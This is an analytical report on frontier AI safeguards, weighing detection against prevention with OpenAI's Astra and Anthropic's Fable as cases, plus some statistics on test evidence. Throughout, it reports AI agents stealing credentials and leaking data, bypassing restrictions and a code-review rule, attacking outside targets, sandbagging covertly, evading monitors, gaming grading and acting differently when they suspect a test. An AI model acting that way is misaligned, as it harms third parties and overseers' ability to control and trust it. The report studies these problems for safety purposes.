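Rolling back a model affects everyone who uses it, but it removes only what the update added, so any fault already present in the earlier version stays. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, then restored an earlier version within days. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that GPT-4o appears to have remained a major driver of delusions and suicides after the rollback. The post is a critic's quickly written opinion, and it is hard to establish what caused any particular case.

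Developers can also withdraw a model from their own staff. The newsletter thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who welcomed the company's decision to take down a popular internal system for further testing, even though this slowed OpenAI's own work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI could make these withdrawals thorough because it held the models itself.

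The same incident caused damage that OpenAI could not reverse by withdrawing the model. The agents had taken passwords and other credentials, which their owners could replace. They had also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. That dataset could be deleted, but no one could be sure that it hadn't been downloaded first.

Released weights create the same problem on a larger scale. If a developer publishes a model and then discovers that it gives dangerous help with pathogens, the developer can remove the download page and ask websites to delete their copies. But people who already have the weights can keep running them and pass copies on, and the developer has no accounts to ban.

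Releasing a corrected model doesn't stop people from misusing copies they already have. Most customers want a software security update because it protects them, but a person using a model to plan an attack has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. Some users will switch, which may reduce accidental harm, but the most dangerous ones can keep using the old model indefinitely.

A developer considering an open release cannot rely on withdrawing the model afterward if something goes wrong. It could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months and monitor how people use it. If it found a serious problem, it could still fix or withdraw the model before publishing the weights.

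### Finding failures that nobody foresaw

Monitoring has an advantage over blocking because it can reveal failures that nobody foresaw. A classifier trained to stop questions about nerve agents will not detect AI agents leaving notes for one another in an internal service. OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, but they found a way around that restriction, and a team at the company noticed one of them using this message board.

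On its alignment blog, OpenAI argues that some failures inevitably appear only once people use a model in the real world. It describes a method where a reasoning model reads conversations, looks for signs in users' reactions that the deployed model did not help them, and tries to work out what went wrong. This can find failures that complaints would miss, because users may not have noticed a problem.

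Developers can turn such findings into tests and training. OpenAI now checks its monitors against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current internal traffic. It has also started to publish what it finds. In September 2026, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Other companies can use reports like these to look for the same problems in their own models before they cause incidents.

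The Hugging Face investigation is an example of how this can improve prevention. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common over one training run that contributed to the model. Training had then reinforced the behavior. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions and stay within their permissions.

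There is some sign of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of tests in the simulation, while Astra never did. The tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so a blocking classifier can't explain the difference. But OpenAI designed the simulation around an incident it already understood, and Astra's good behavior there may not extend to situations that look different.

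OpenAI also found that its production safeguards might have helped in July. Running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer in OpenAI's products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Without the investigation, the company might not have learned how much these safeguards affected this behavior.

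Better isolation has been harder to achieve. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and network controls after July. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Just over three weeks later, a different failure let the research model in the September incident get online.

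## Do claims of reduced risk rest mainly on detection?

Most claims of reduced risk don't rest mainly on detection, though their basis differs by risk. When OpenAI and Anthropic argue that a model is safe enough to release, their claims about misuse rest mainly on blocking dangerous answers and limiting access. Their claims about misaligned action rest mainly on evidence that the model isn't inclined to cause harm, with monitoring as a backup. Their claims about weight theft seem to rest on preventive security, but the companies publish too little to test this. Detection matters more than this suggests, because monitors supply much of the evidence that a model behaves well.

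### Removing one control at a time

Developers list many safeguards when they release a model but rarely rank them. To find the ones that matter, we can imagine removing each one and ask whether the developer's conclusion would still follow from the rest.

The answer depends on how much risk the developer accepts. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of attacks and a classifier stops 95% of whatever reaches it. Together they let through 0.5% of attacks. Refusal training alone would let through 10%, and the classifier alone 5%. A developer that accepted at most 1% would need both controls, while one that accepted 10% could drop either. OpenAI's standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, sets no such limit, so applying the test takes judgment.

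Counting controls doesn't show whether a claim of reduced risk rests mainly on detection. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed seven protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid response and weight security. Four of them mainly detect or correct problems, but Anthropic's conclusion may depend more on the other three.

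The table applies the test to Astra and Claude Fable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards behind Astra's September release. Anthropic sets out its reasoning about Fable across its August Risk Report and later launch documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the newest system card's section on alignment risk a "delta", or set of changes to an earlier assessment, so the August argument still matters.

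| Model | Risk | Control | Type | Would the conclusion survive without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Misuse | Refusal training | Preventive | Unclear, since classifiers would remain |
| Astra | Misuse | Classifiers that block answers | Preventive | No |
| Astra | Misuse | Vetting for advanced cyber work | Preventive | No |
| Astra | Misuse | Account reviews and bans | Detective, then corrective | Weakened, especially for biology |
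| Astra | Weight theft | Encryption, access controls, network limits | Preventive | Probably not, but no published test results |
| Astra | Weight theft | Alerts for copying of weights | Detective | Too little detail to tell |
| Astra | Misaligned action | Alignment training | Preventive | No |
| Astra | Misaligned action | Monitor that can pause the agent | Detective, and preventive if in time | Weakened |
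| Fable | Misuse | Biology and cyber safeguards | Preventive | No |
| Fable | Misuse | Offline monitoring and threat intelligence | Detective | Probably at first, but new jailbreaks might go unnoticed |
| Fable | Weight theft | Weight security | Mostly preventive | Probably not, but too little detail to test |
| Fable | Misaligned action | Sandboxes, code review, blocking classifiers | Preventive | Weakened |
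| Fable | Misaligned action | After-the-fact monitoring | Detective | Weakened |

### Misuse: the claim depends on blocking

The test is easy to apply to Claude Fable because Anthropic has released the same underlying model in a second form, Claude Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that these are what allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Organizations that want Mythos for cyber or biomedical work have to apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same arrangement. Without the extra safeguards, Fable would be much like Mythos, which Anthropic doesn't offer to the general public.

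OpenAI has published figures on the effect of its access limits. On a set of tasks that involve writing a working exploit to prove that a software flaw is real, Astra completes 2.4% in its standard configuration and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks like those security teams run on their own systems, the figures are 7.4% and 76.9%. These tasks represent legitimate work, so they don't measure how well the safeguards hold against a determined attacker. But the results do show that Astra can complete most of the tasks and that its standard configuration usually stops it from doing so.

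The blocking classifiers seem just as necessary. Astra's own training leads it to refuse 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the prompts because they tended to work on earlier models, so part of the gain comes from that selection. Failing to refuse the other 8.5% would still be a lot for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

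One of Astra's safeguards uses detection to prevent harm. In higher-risk uses, small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it generates text. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system stops showing text to the user while a second check determines whether to block the answer. With blocking monitors like this one, a developer can rely heavily on monitoring without relying on after-the-fact detection.

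After-the-fact detection matters more for biology. OpenAI reasons that someone trying to make a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about one layer of safeguards missing a single answer. It relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction", and bans require someone to notice the attempts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Some of the answers Astra gave may have been of little use to an attacker, but the figure helps explain why OpenAI wants to catch people who keep asking.

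Detection also helps against cyberattacks that a user splits into harmless-looking steps, as in the Claude Code espionage campaign. When OpenAI judges an account higher risk, it can make the model refuse a wider range of requests, so a detective control triggers a stricter preventive one.

A real case at Anthropic came close to the removal test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August Risk Report revealed that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. Contractors are a smaller and more easily identified group than the public, so the danger per chat was probably lower. But an argument that depends on a blocking classifier doesn't cover chats where the classifier is off. Auditors would call this a failure of operation rather than design.

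Overall, claims of reduced misuse risk do not rest mainly on detection. Bans, threat intelligence and jailbreak repair keep the protection from weakening over time, but neither company could easily defend a general release on those measures alone.

### Weight theft: too little detail to test

OpenAI's system card describes its security controls in two paragraphs, which list access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing connections, and monitoring with dedicated alerts for copying of weights. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it encrypts saved versions of Astra. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists weight security first among its "blocking interventions" against misaligned models, so Anthropic treats weight security as protection against both theft and its own models.

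Most of these controls are preventive, which suits an irreversible loss. An alert might still let staff stop a slow transfer before it finishes. OpenAI doesn't publish how long a transfer would take, how quickly staff would respond or how often testers have managed to copy anything, so readers can't tell how much its conclusion depends on the alerts.

There may be a good reason for this. The safeguards section of the system card summarizes an internal report that OpenAI keeps partly private because the details could help attackers. But OpenAI could keep the testers' methods private and still publish the share of simulated thefts that its security team stopped.

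In one case, OpenAI applies something like the removal test to its own security. It gave Astra 22 targets modeled on software in its internal systems, including programs that run code and proxies that filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke into ten of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. OpenAI says that the security of this software is not "load bearing", because further layers such as hardened virtual machines surround it. This could well be right, but the claim depends on those outer layers, and the published results cover only the inner one.

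Theft also undermines the argument about misuse, because a stolen copy of Astra or Fable, like a model with open weights, runs without the developer's safeguards. A developer that claims to have reduced misuse therefore has to show that its weights are secure, but there is much less published evidence about weight security than about jailbreaks.

### Misaligned action: good behavior first, monitoring second

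OpenAI ranks alignment above detection as a control on misaligned action. Alignment here means how reliably the model itself respects its instructions and limits. OpenAI calls it the "primary lever" and says there is no substitute for it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described rapid detection and containment as "a second layer of defense" that it hopes future models will never trigger.

OpenAI's release decision fits this ranking. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's does, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. It released the model despite this weaker monitoring, mainly because Astra did better in tests of whether it respects restrictions.

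OpenAI also accepts that its automatic stopping has gaps. It warns that harm can occur before its monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside an agent's work without holding up each action. For some requests from outside software, including some to Astra, the system can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation, because nothing links one request to the next.

Another set of tests, run by OpenAI, measured the effect of removing a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. The tests put models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and chances to do damage. Without the policy, the share of runs with a misaligned outcome rose from 8.0% to 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.0% to 3.4% for Astra.

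Monitoring is still useful. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra in a simulation, and its monitor flagged 34 for serious misalignment, less than half as many as for Sol. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags. In one case, a rule allowed only reviewed code into a live product, and Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. Flags aren't confirmed harms, and OpenAI cautions that internal tasks differ from outside use. But a model used for a million tasks would still do some things that its users would strongly object to, and a monitor that can pause it should stop some of them early.

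Anthropic's August argument follows a similar order. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then argues that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behavior without Anthropic knowing. It turns to mitigation only after that, claiming that catastrophic harm from such a model is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

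Under most readings of "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", the evidence that the model is well-behaved reduces the risk more than the controls do. To use invented numbers, suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that the model is badly misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the controls would then prevent a catastrophe. The chance of misalignment that nothing stops is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. Without the controls, it rises to 2%. Without the evidence about the model's character, we might put the chance of misalignment at 30%, and the risk would be 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%.

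Anthropic's first claim is harder to classify. Evidence that a model can't hide what it is doing is about capability, but it is reassuring only if someone is watching, so it supports a detective control. Anthropic also argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats, which makes sense because a late alert helps mainly with the reversible ones.

Google's document on Gemini 4 Argon also provides evidence about the model's inclinations. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Neither finding shows whether Google's conclusion would hold without its monitors.

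### The case that detection matters more than it seems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation. Much of what developers do about misaligned action works this way. In August, OpenAI announced that it would monitor all agentic uses of Astra internally, using monitors that trigger a security response to review and interrupt risky activity. The Hugging Face incident showed that this response can fail.

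The strongest argument for the importance of detection is that a developer can remove a monitor from its list of controls and still depend on it to show that a model is safe. OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned rests partly on 54,218 replayed tasks, which its monitor judged by reading the model's reasoning. If Astra has become better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, some of the apparent improvement might be better hiding.

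OpenAI seems to recognize this. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations.

Several of OpenAI's tests avoid the problem by checking what the model did. In the simulated workplaces, for instance, a data leak counts as a failure whatever the model wrote beforehand. OpenAI now also requires models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, which makes those tests part of a preventive control.

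But good results in tests may not carry over to real use. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI repeated its comparison using only tasks where neither model showed such awareness in its reasoning, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This partly addresses the concern, but it cannot rule out that the models knew they were being tested without mentioning it in their reasoning.

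UK AISI's results also depended heavily on how the test was set up. It gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500. Nothing real was at risk. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so it might behave better in reality.

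A case at Anthropic makes that excuse less comforting. US Rep. Casar's office wrote to the company about an incident in which Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic says the earliest of these incidents took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

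Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If so, neither the evidence of good behavior nor the monitoring protected anyone during those months. Monitoring then looks like a weaker backup than the word suggests, though this doesn't make detection the main basis of Anthropic's claim.

The developers' conclusions about misaligned action rest mainly on evidence about the model's inclinations. Monitoring is secondary as a safeguard but much more important as a source of that evidence.

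### When the claim is that the model can't do it

Some claims of low risk involve no safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra falls below its High threshold for AI self-improvement and below its Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Its framework therefore doesn't require special safeguards for self-improvement or the strongest safeguards for biological and chemical weapons. For these claims, the removal test can be applied only to the evaluation.

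The evidence for such claims comes from test scores. For example, Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which was more than Sol fixed but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Astra also scored below the Critical thresholds on four tests related to designing new biological threats. OpenAI notes that such results are a lower bound on ability, because better tools or longer runs might reveal more.

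A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may decline some it could answer correctly, which would make its score too low. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold for High.

No such correction exists for sandbagging, in which a model gives wrong answers on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately missed questions. With Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

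Astra was following instructions in these tests, and nothing suggests that it sandbagged OpenAI's real capability tests. But the claim that a model lacks an ability now depends partly on the claim that it wouldn't hide that ability. The two claims were easier to separate for less capable models.

This third reading doesn't fit cyber misuse. OpenAI says Astra has the dangerous capability, so the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards. As models improve, developers will probably also have to stop relying on evidence that a model lacks other dangerous capabilities, and rely instead on controls or on evidence that the model behaves well.

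### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, object that developers' frameworks imply more confidence than is warranted. A framework in which developers test the model, apply safeguards, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable suggests that they can measure the model's capabilities, the safeguards' effectiveness, and the remaining risk well enough to decide.

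OpenAI concluded, for example, that its safeguards for Astra "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In the system card, it also reports that its monitors have become less reliable and that the model often recognizes tests. Six days after publication, it added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. These statements can all be true, but someone who reads only the conclusion would be more confident than the evidence allows.

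The best reply to critics is that developers have to decide under uncertainty, and that "sufficient" never meant "certain". The frameworks also lead companies to publish the evidence that critics use against them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, including some alarming things, and that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. Risk estimates can also go up. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

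The reply works fairly well for misuse. Testers can attack a classifier thousands of times and count how often they succeed, so a developer can base its confidence on results that others could try to reproduce. The reply works less well for weight theft, where the developers publish almost no results.

For misaligned action, the objection seems mostly right. The main evidence comes from observing a model that may know it is being observed, and neither company can yet say how much that distorts the results. Anthropic was honest to raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low", but it doesn't attach a probability to either term, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

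## What evidence would show that a control actually blocks harm?

The evidence for a control is strong when tests show that skilled attackers rarely get past it and that less harm happens with it on than off. Records from real use should then agree with the tests. The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer describes the control | What the control should do | Whether anyone is running it |
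| Records show it was running | It covered the activity in question | Whether it stops anything |
| It stops known attacks | It works on cases the developer has already seen | New attacks |
| Skilled testers who adapt their attacks rarely beat it | How much effort a new attack takes | Attackers with more time or better tools |
| Harm falls when it is on, compared with off | The control causes the reduction | Whether the test resembles real attacks |
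| Field records agree | The result carries over to real use | Harm that nobody noticed, and future models |

Strong test results for a control don't make up for gaps in where it runs. Anthropic's classifiers held up well against skilled testers, but they blocked nothing in the contractor chats where they were off for eleven months. To catch such gaps, a developer could send each product an hourly test message that is harmless but that the classifier should block. A missing filter would then show up within the hour.

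### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers attack a control 300 times and never get through. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each attempt independently has a chance *q* of success, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives roughly

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a control doesn't fail in 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, we need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*.

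These bounds hold only if the attempts are independent. Suppose ten testers made the 300 attempts, and each tried 30 versions of one trick. If all the versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the testers have run only ten trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

Adaptive attackers change a control's failure rate over time, because they drop methods that fail and build on those that nearly work. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak, it may work almost every time for everyone who has a copy. The failure rate before the discovery would then not predict the rate afterwards.

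Hours of effort are a better measure than attempts, though they also need careful interpretation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. If every hour had the same chance of producing one, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one discovery per 580 hours. If 10,000 people each spend ten hours trying after release, the test results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 170 discoveries, and other people could use even a single jailbreak if its finder posted it online.

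### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine controls so that one catches what another misses. If two controls each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

But suppose that 30% of each control's failures have a cause that defeats both. For example, two classifiers trained on the same examples may both fail to recognize a request written in code. That shared cause lets through 3% of attacks. Each control also misses 7% for reasons of its own, and both do so at once about 0.07² = 0.5% of the time. The total is

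0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 3.5%,

or 35 attacks in 1,000 instead of ten.

Adding a third control with the same weakness lowers the miss rate only slightly, to about 3.0%, whereas three independent controls would have a miss rate of 0.1%. In this example, the developer would do better to fix the shared weakness or add a control that works differently, such as an identity check.

Testers can measure how much two controls overlap by running the same attacks against each one alone and then against both together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends both kinds of test because testing a control alone helps developers locate a weakness, while testing controls together can reveal problems in how they interact, even when each works correctly. If a developer publishes only the separate miss rates, readers cannot tell whether multiplying them gives the combined miss rate.

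### Comparing harm with the control on and off

Giving people a realistic but harmless task and seeing how far they get would come closer to measuring harm than even a perfect count of blocked answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a trial of this kind for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, and the difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

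Adding a group that uses the model with its safeguards on would also measure how well the safeguards work. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without a model, 30% with the safeguards off and 12% with them on. The safeguards would have removed 18 of the 20 percentage points that the model added, or 90%.

Such trials need many people. With 100 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the help the guarded model still gives runs from about −7 to +11 percentage points, so that model could still give half as much help as the unguarded one. Narrowing the margin to two points either way would take about 1,900 people per group, which may be why developers mostly count answers instead.

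To test a control against misaligned action, a developer can run an agent in a simulation thousands of times with the control on and then off, so sample size is less of a problem. OpenAI did this with the policy on asking for approval, which it removed from its models' instructions. But the simulation may not be realistic enough, especially for a model that often recognizes tests.

Field records help to check whether such results hold outside the test. A developer might count the successful jailbreaks in its logs each month, but that count includes only those its own monitoring finds. It is therefore useful to also track incidents that outsiders notice first, as when Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI did. If victims keep finding incidents before the developer does, its monitoring is probably weak, even if it records few incidents itself.

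### From test results to a safety case

One way to decide whether all this evidence is enough is to use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model can do it and argues that the safeguards are good enough.

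UK AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* (2025) sets out five steps for building a control case. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, including which attacker and harm they must address. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and explains why this is sufficient. Stating the requirement first makes it harder to weaken it after a bad result.

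Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through these steps for an imaginary developer:

1. The developer turns its acceptable level of risk into a number, such as expected deaths per year.
2. It defines the attacker. In the example, this is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.
3. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get answers. The developer grades each answer against what the unguarded model would give, and records how many requests each tester fulfills over time.
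4. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.
5. The developer uses a model of attackers' behavior to convert the extra effort into an estimate of risk.
6. It keeps testing after release. If the estimate is heading above the limit, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

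The fourth step would supply the missing evidence on identity checks.

The fifth step needs some mathematics. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year and *D* the damage from a successful one. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. The yearly risk is then

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

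Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only slow attackers down. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. Getting past the safeguards for those requests adds *E*(*r*) days. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later:

*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*).

Suppose an attack needs 600 answers from a model at ten a day, which takes 60 days. Ten people try each year, and anyone who gets all 600 answers has a 2% chance of success. If half of the ten would persist for 60 days, an unguarded model leads to 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 successful attacks a year. If safeguards add 90 days and only one person in ten would persist for the full 150, that falls to 0.02. Without any model, there might be 0.01 successful attacks a year, so releasing the guarded model adds 0.01. At 1,000 deaths per attack, that is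 ten expected deaths a year, which the developer compares with its limit.

These inputs are invented, but they show that the argument depends heavily on how long would-be attackers persist, and nobody has good data on that. If one person in five would persist for 150 days, instead of one in ten, the added risk triples to 0.03.

A universal jailbreak could remove most of the 90 days overnight. Clymer and colleagues simulate this and find, with their example settings, that the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need time to use what they get from the model. A response within one month would therefore be fast enough. Clymer and colleagues accept that the method suits slow attacks and that it would be hard to make such a case when the harm takes only a few requests.

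Their model also treats attempts as independent and assumes attackers send the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model. They say some of their assumptions are false but that developers can choose cautious values. Much of the supporting evidence in the example is "expert assessment", so the final number can look more precise than its inputs.

They argued that the model would behave the same way in tests as in use, partly because language models seemed unable to fake good behavior reliably. After Astra's results on covert sandbagging, a developer would need better evidence that its model can't do this. Their other reason, that a misaligned model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices build weapons, still seems sound.

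### Setting the required result in advance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect such evidence to a decision. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity. It then pairs a key risk indicator, which measures the danger (for example, a model's score on hacking tasks), with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold too.

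One fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60%, the developer must reach level 3 on RAND's security scale to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer can't reach that level, it pauses development.

The three numbers depend on one another. A developer that wants to release a more capable model at the same tolerance has to show better safeguards. If it can't improve them, it has to limit the model's capabilities or admit that it is accepting more risk. Most of the developers' own frameworks don't link the three numbers in this way.

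Suppose a control must let through no more than 1% of attacks. A developer that saw no failures in 50 trials has an observed failure rate of zero, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 6%. The developer should compare that bound with the threshold, because if it used the observed rate, it could pass simply by testing less.

Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to damage in this way remains difficult. They suggest asking panels of experts to estimate each step of an attack, using measurements where possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. Rough numbers would still be better than words such as "sufficient", because outsiders could see which estimate they disagreed with.

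### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Training needs a different safety case from release, since a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard.

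According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documented case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone outside the group that wrote it must then look for flaws and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

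Some of these rules would be easy to test. For example, one requires a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. An auditor could plant an alert, tell the staff on duty to ignore it, and see whether the run pauses. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of agents' actions, which would help show that a monitor was running on a given day.

The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs when a new finding might invalidate the safety case. Such a plan might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the team that noticed the first warning signs had told the people responsible for the safety case.

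As 卜 describes them, the guidelines call for monitors that catch most known kinds of misbehavior, but they don't set a minimum detection rate. The dissenting author and the leaders with a veto work for the company whose run they might stop. OpenAI says it is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to revise them.

### Who should check?

A developer knows its own systems best, but it loses money when a test delays a release. Campos and colleagues recommend internal auditors who report to the board, as in other industries, so that the auditors aren't controlled by the managers whose work they check. They also recommend outside auditors and independent evaluators, because internal auditors may lack technical expertise.

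Outsiders need enough access to see whether a control is running. One option is to embed assessors inside the developer, which GovAI discussed in September 2026. An embedded assessor could notice a gap like the one before the Hugging Face break-in, when a monitor didn't cover a particular test. Someone who attacks only the public product would have no way of knowing about such a gap. But assessors who work closely with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. Assessors can find new weaknesses even during a short stay, as the three-week outside test of OpenAI's monitoring shows.

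UK AISI notes that state-backed evaluators can also use their own national security expertise, which matters for weapons risks. However, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A developer that disliked its findings could give it less access next time. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI called for stronger public institutions that test models before release and support independent assessment.

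In its October agenda, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that new risks are emerging during development itself. It plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and isn't asking for the power to set rules. This may be the realistic course while the methods are immature. The institute's December *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood", and an auditor can't apply a standard for monitors if nobody knows what a good result looks like.

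Outside testers can also cause harm, so anyone who tests a frontier model needs their own preventive and detective controls. During one of the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most work: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests.

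From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No other US state had passed such a requirement. The audits will show whether controls work if auditors test them directly, for example by attacking the classifier from a test account or planting an alert and timing the response. Comparing a developer's procedures with its published framework will mostly show whether the developer did what it promised.

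### When the catastrophe has never happened

Field records can't directly show that a control prevents something that has never happened. By the reasoning used for trials with no failures, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%. Society would not want to collect the data needed to rule out smaller risks. A skeptic could conclude that claims about preventing catastrophe can only ever rest on tests and opinion.

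Other industries deal with this by studying the smaller events that come before a disaster. Campos and colleagues describe how nuclear and aviation engineers trace the possible consequences of an initial failure and work backward from an accident to its possible causes. The engineers can then estimate how likely each step is.

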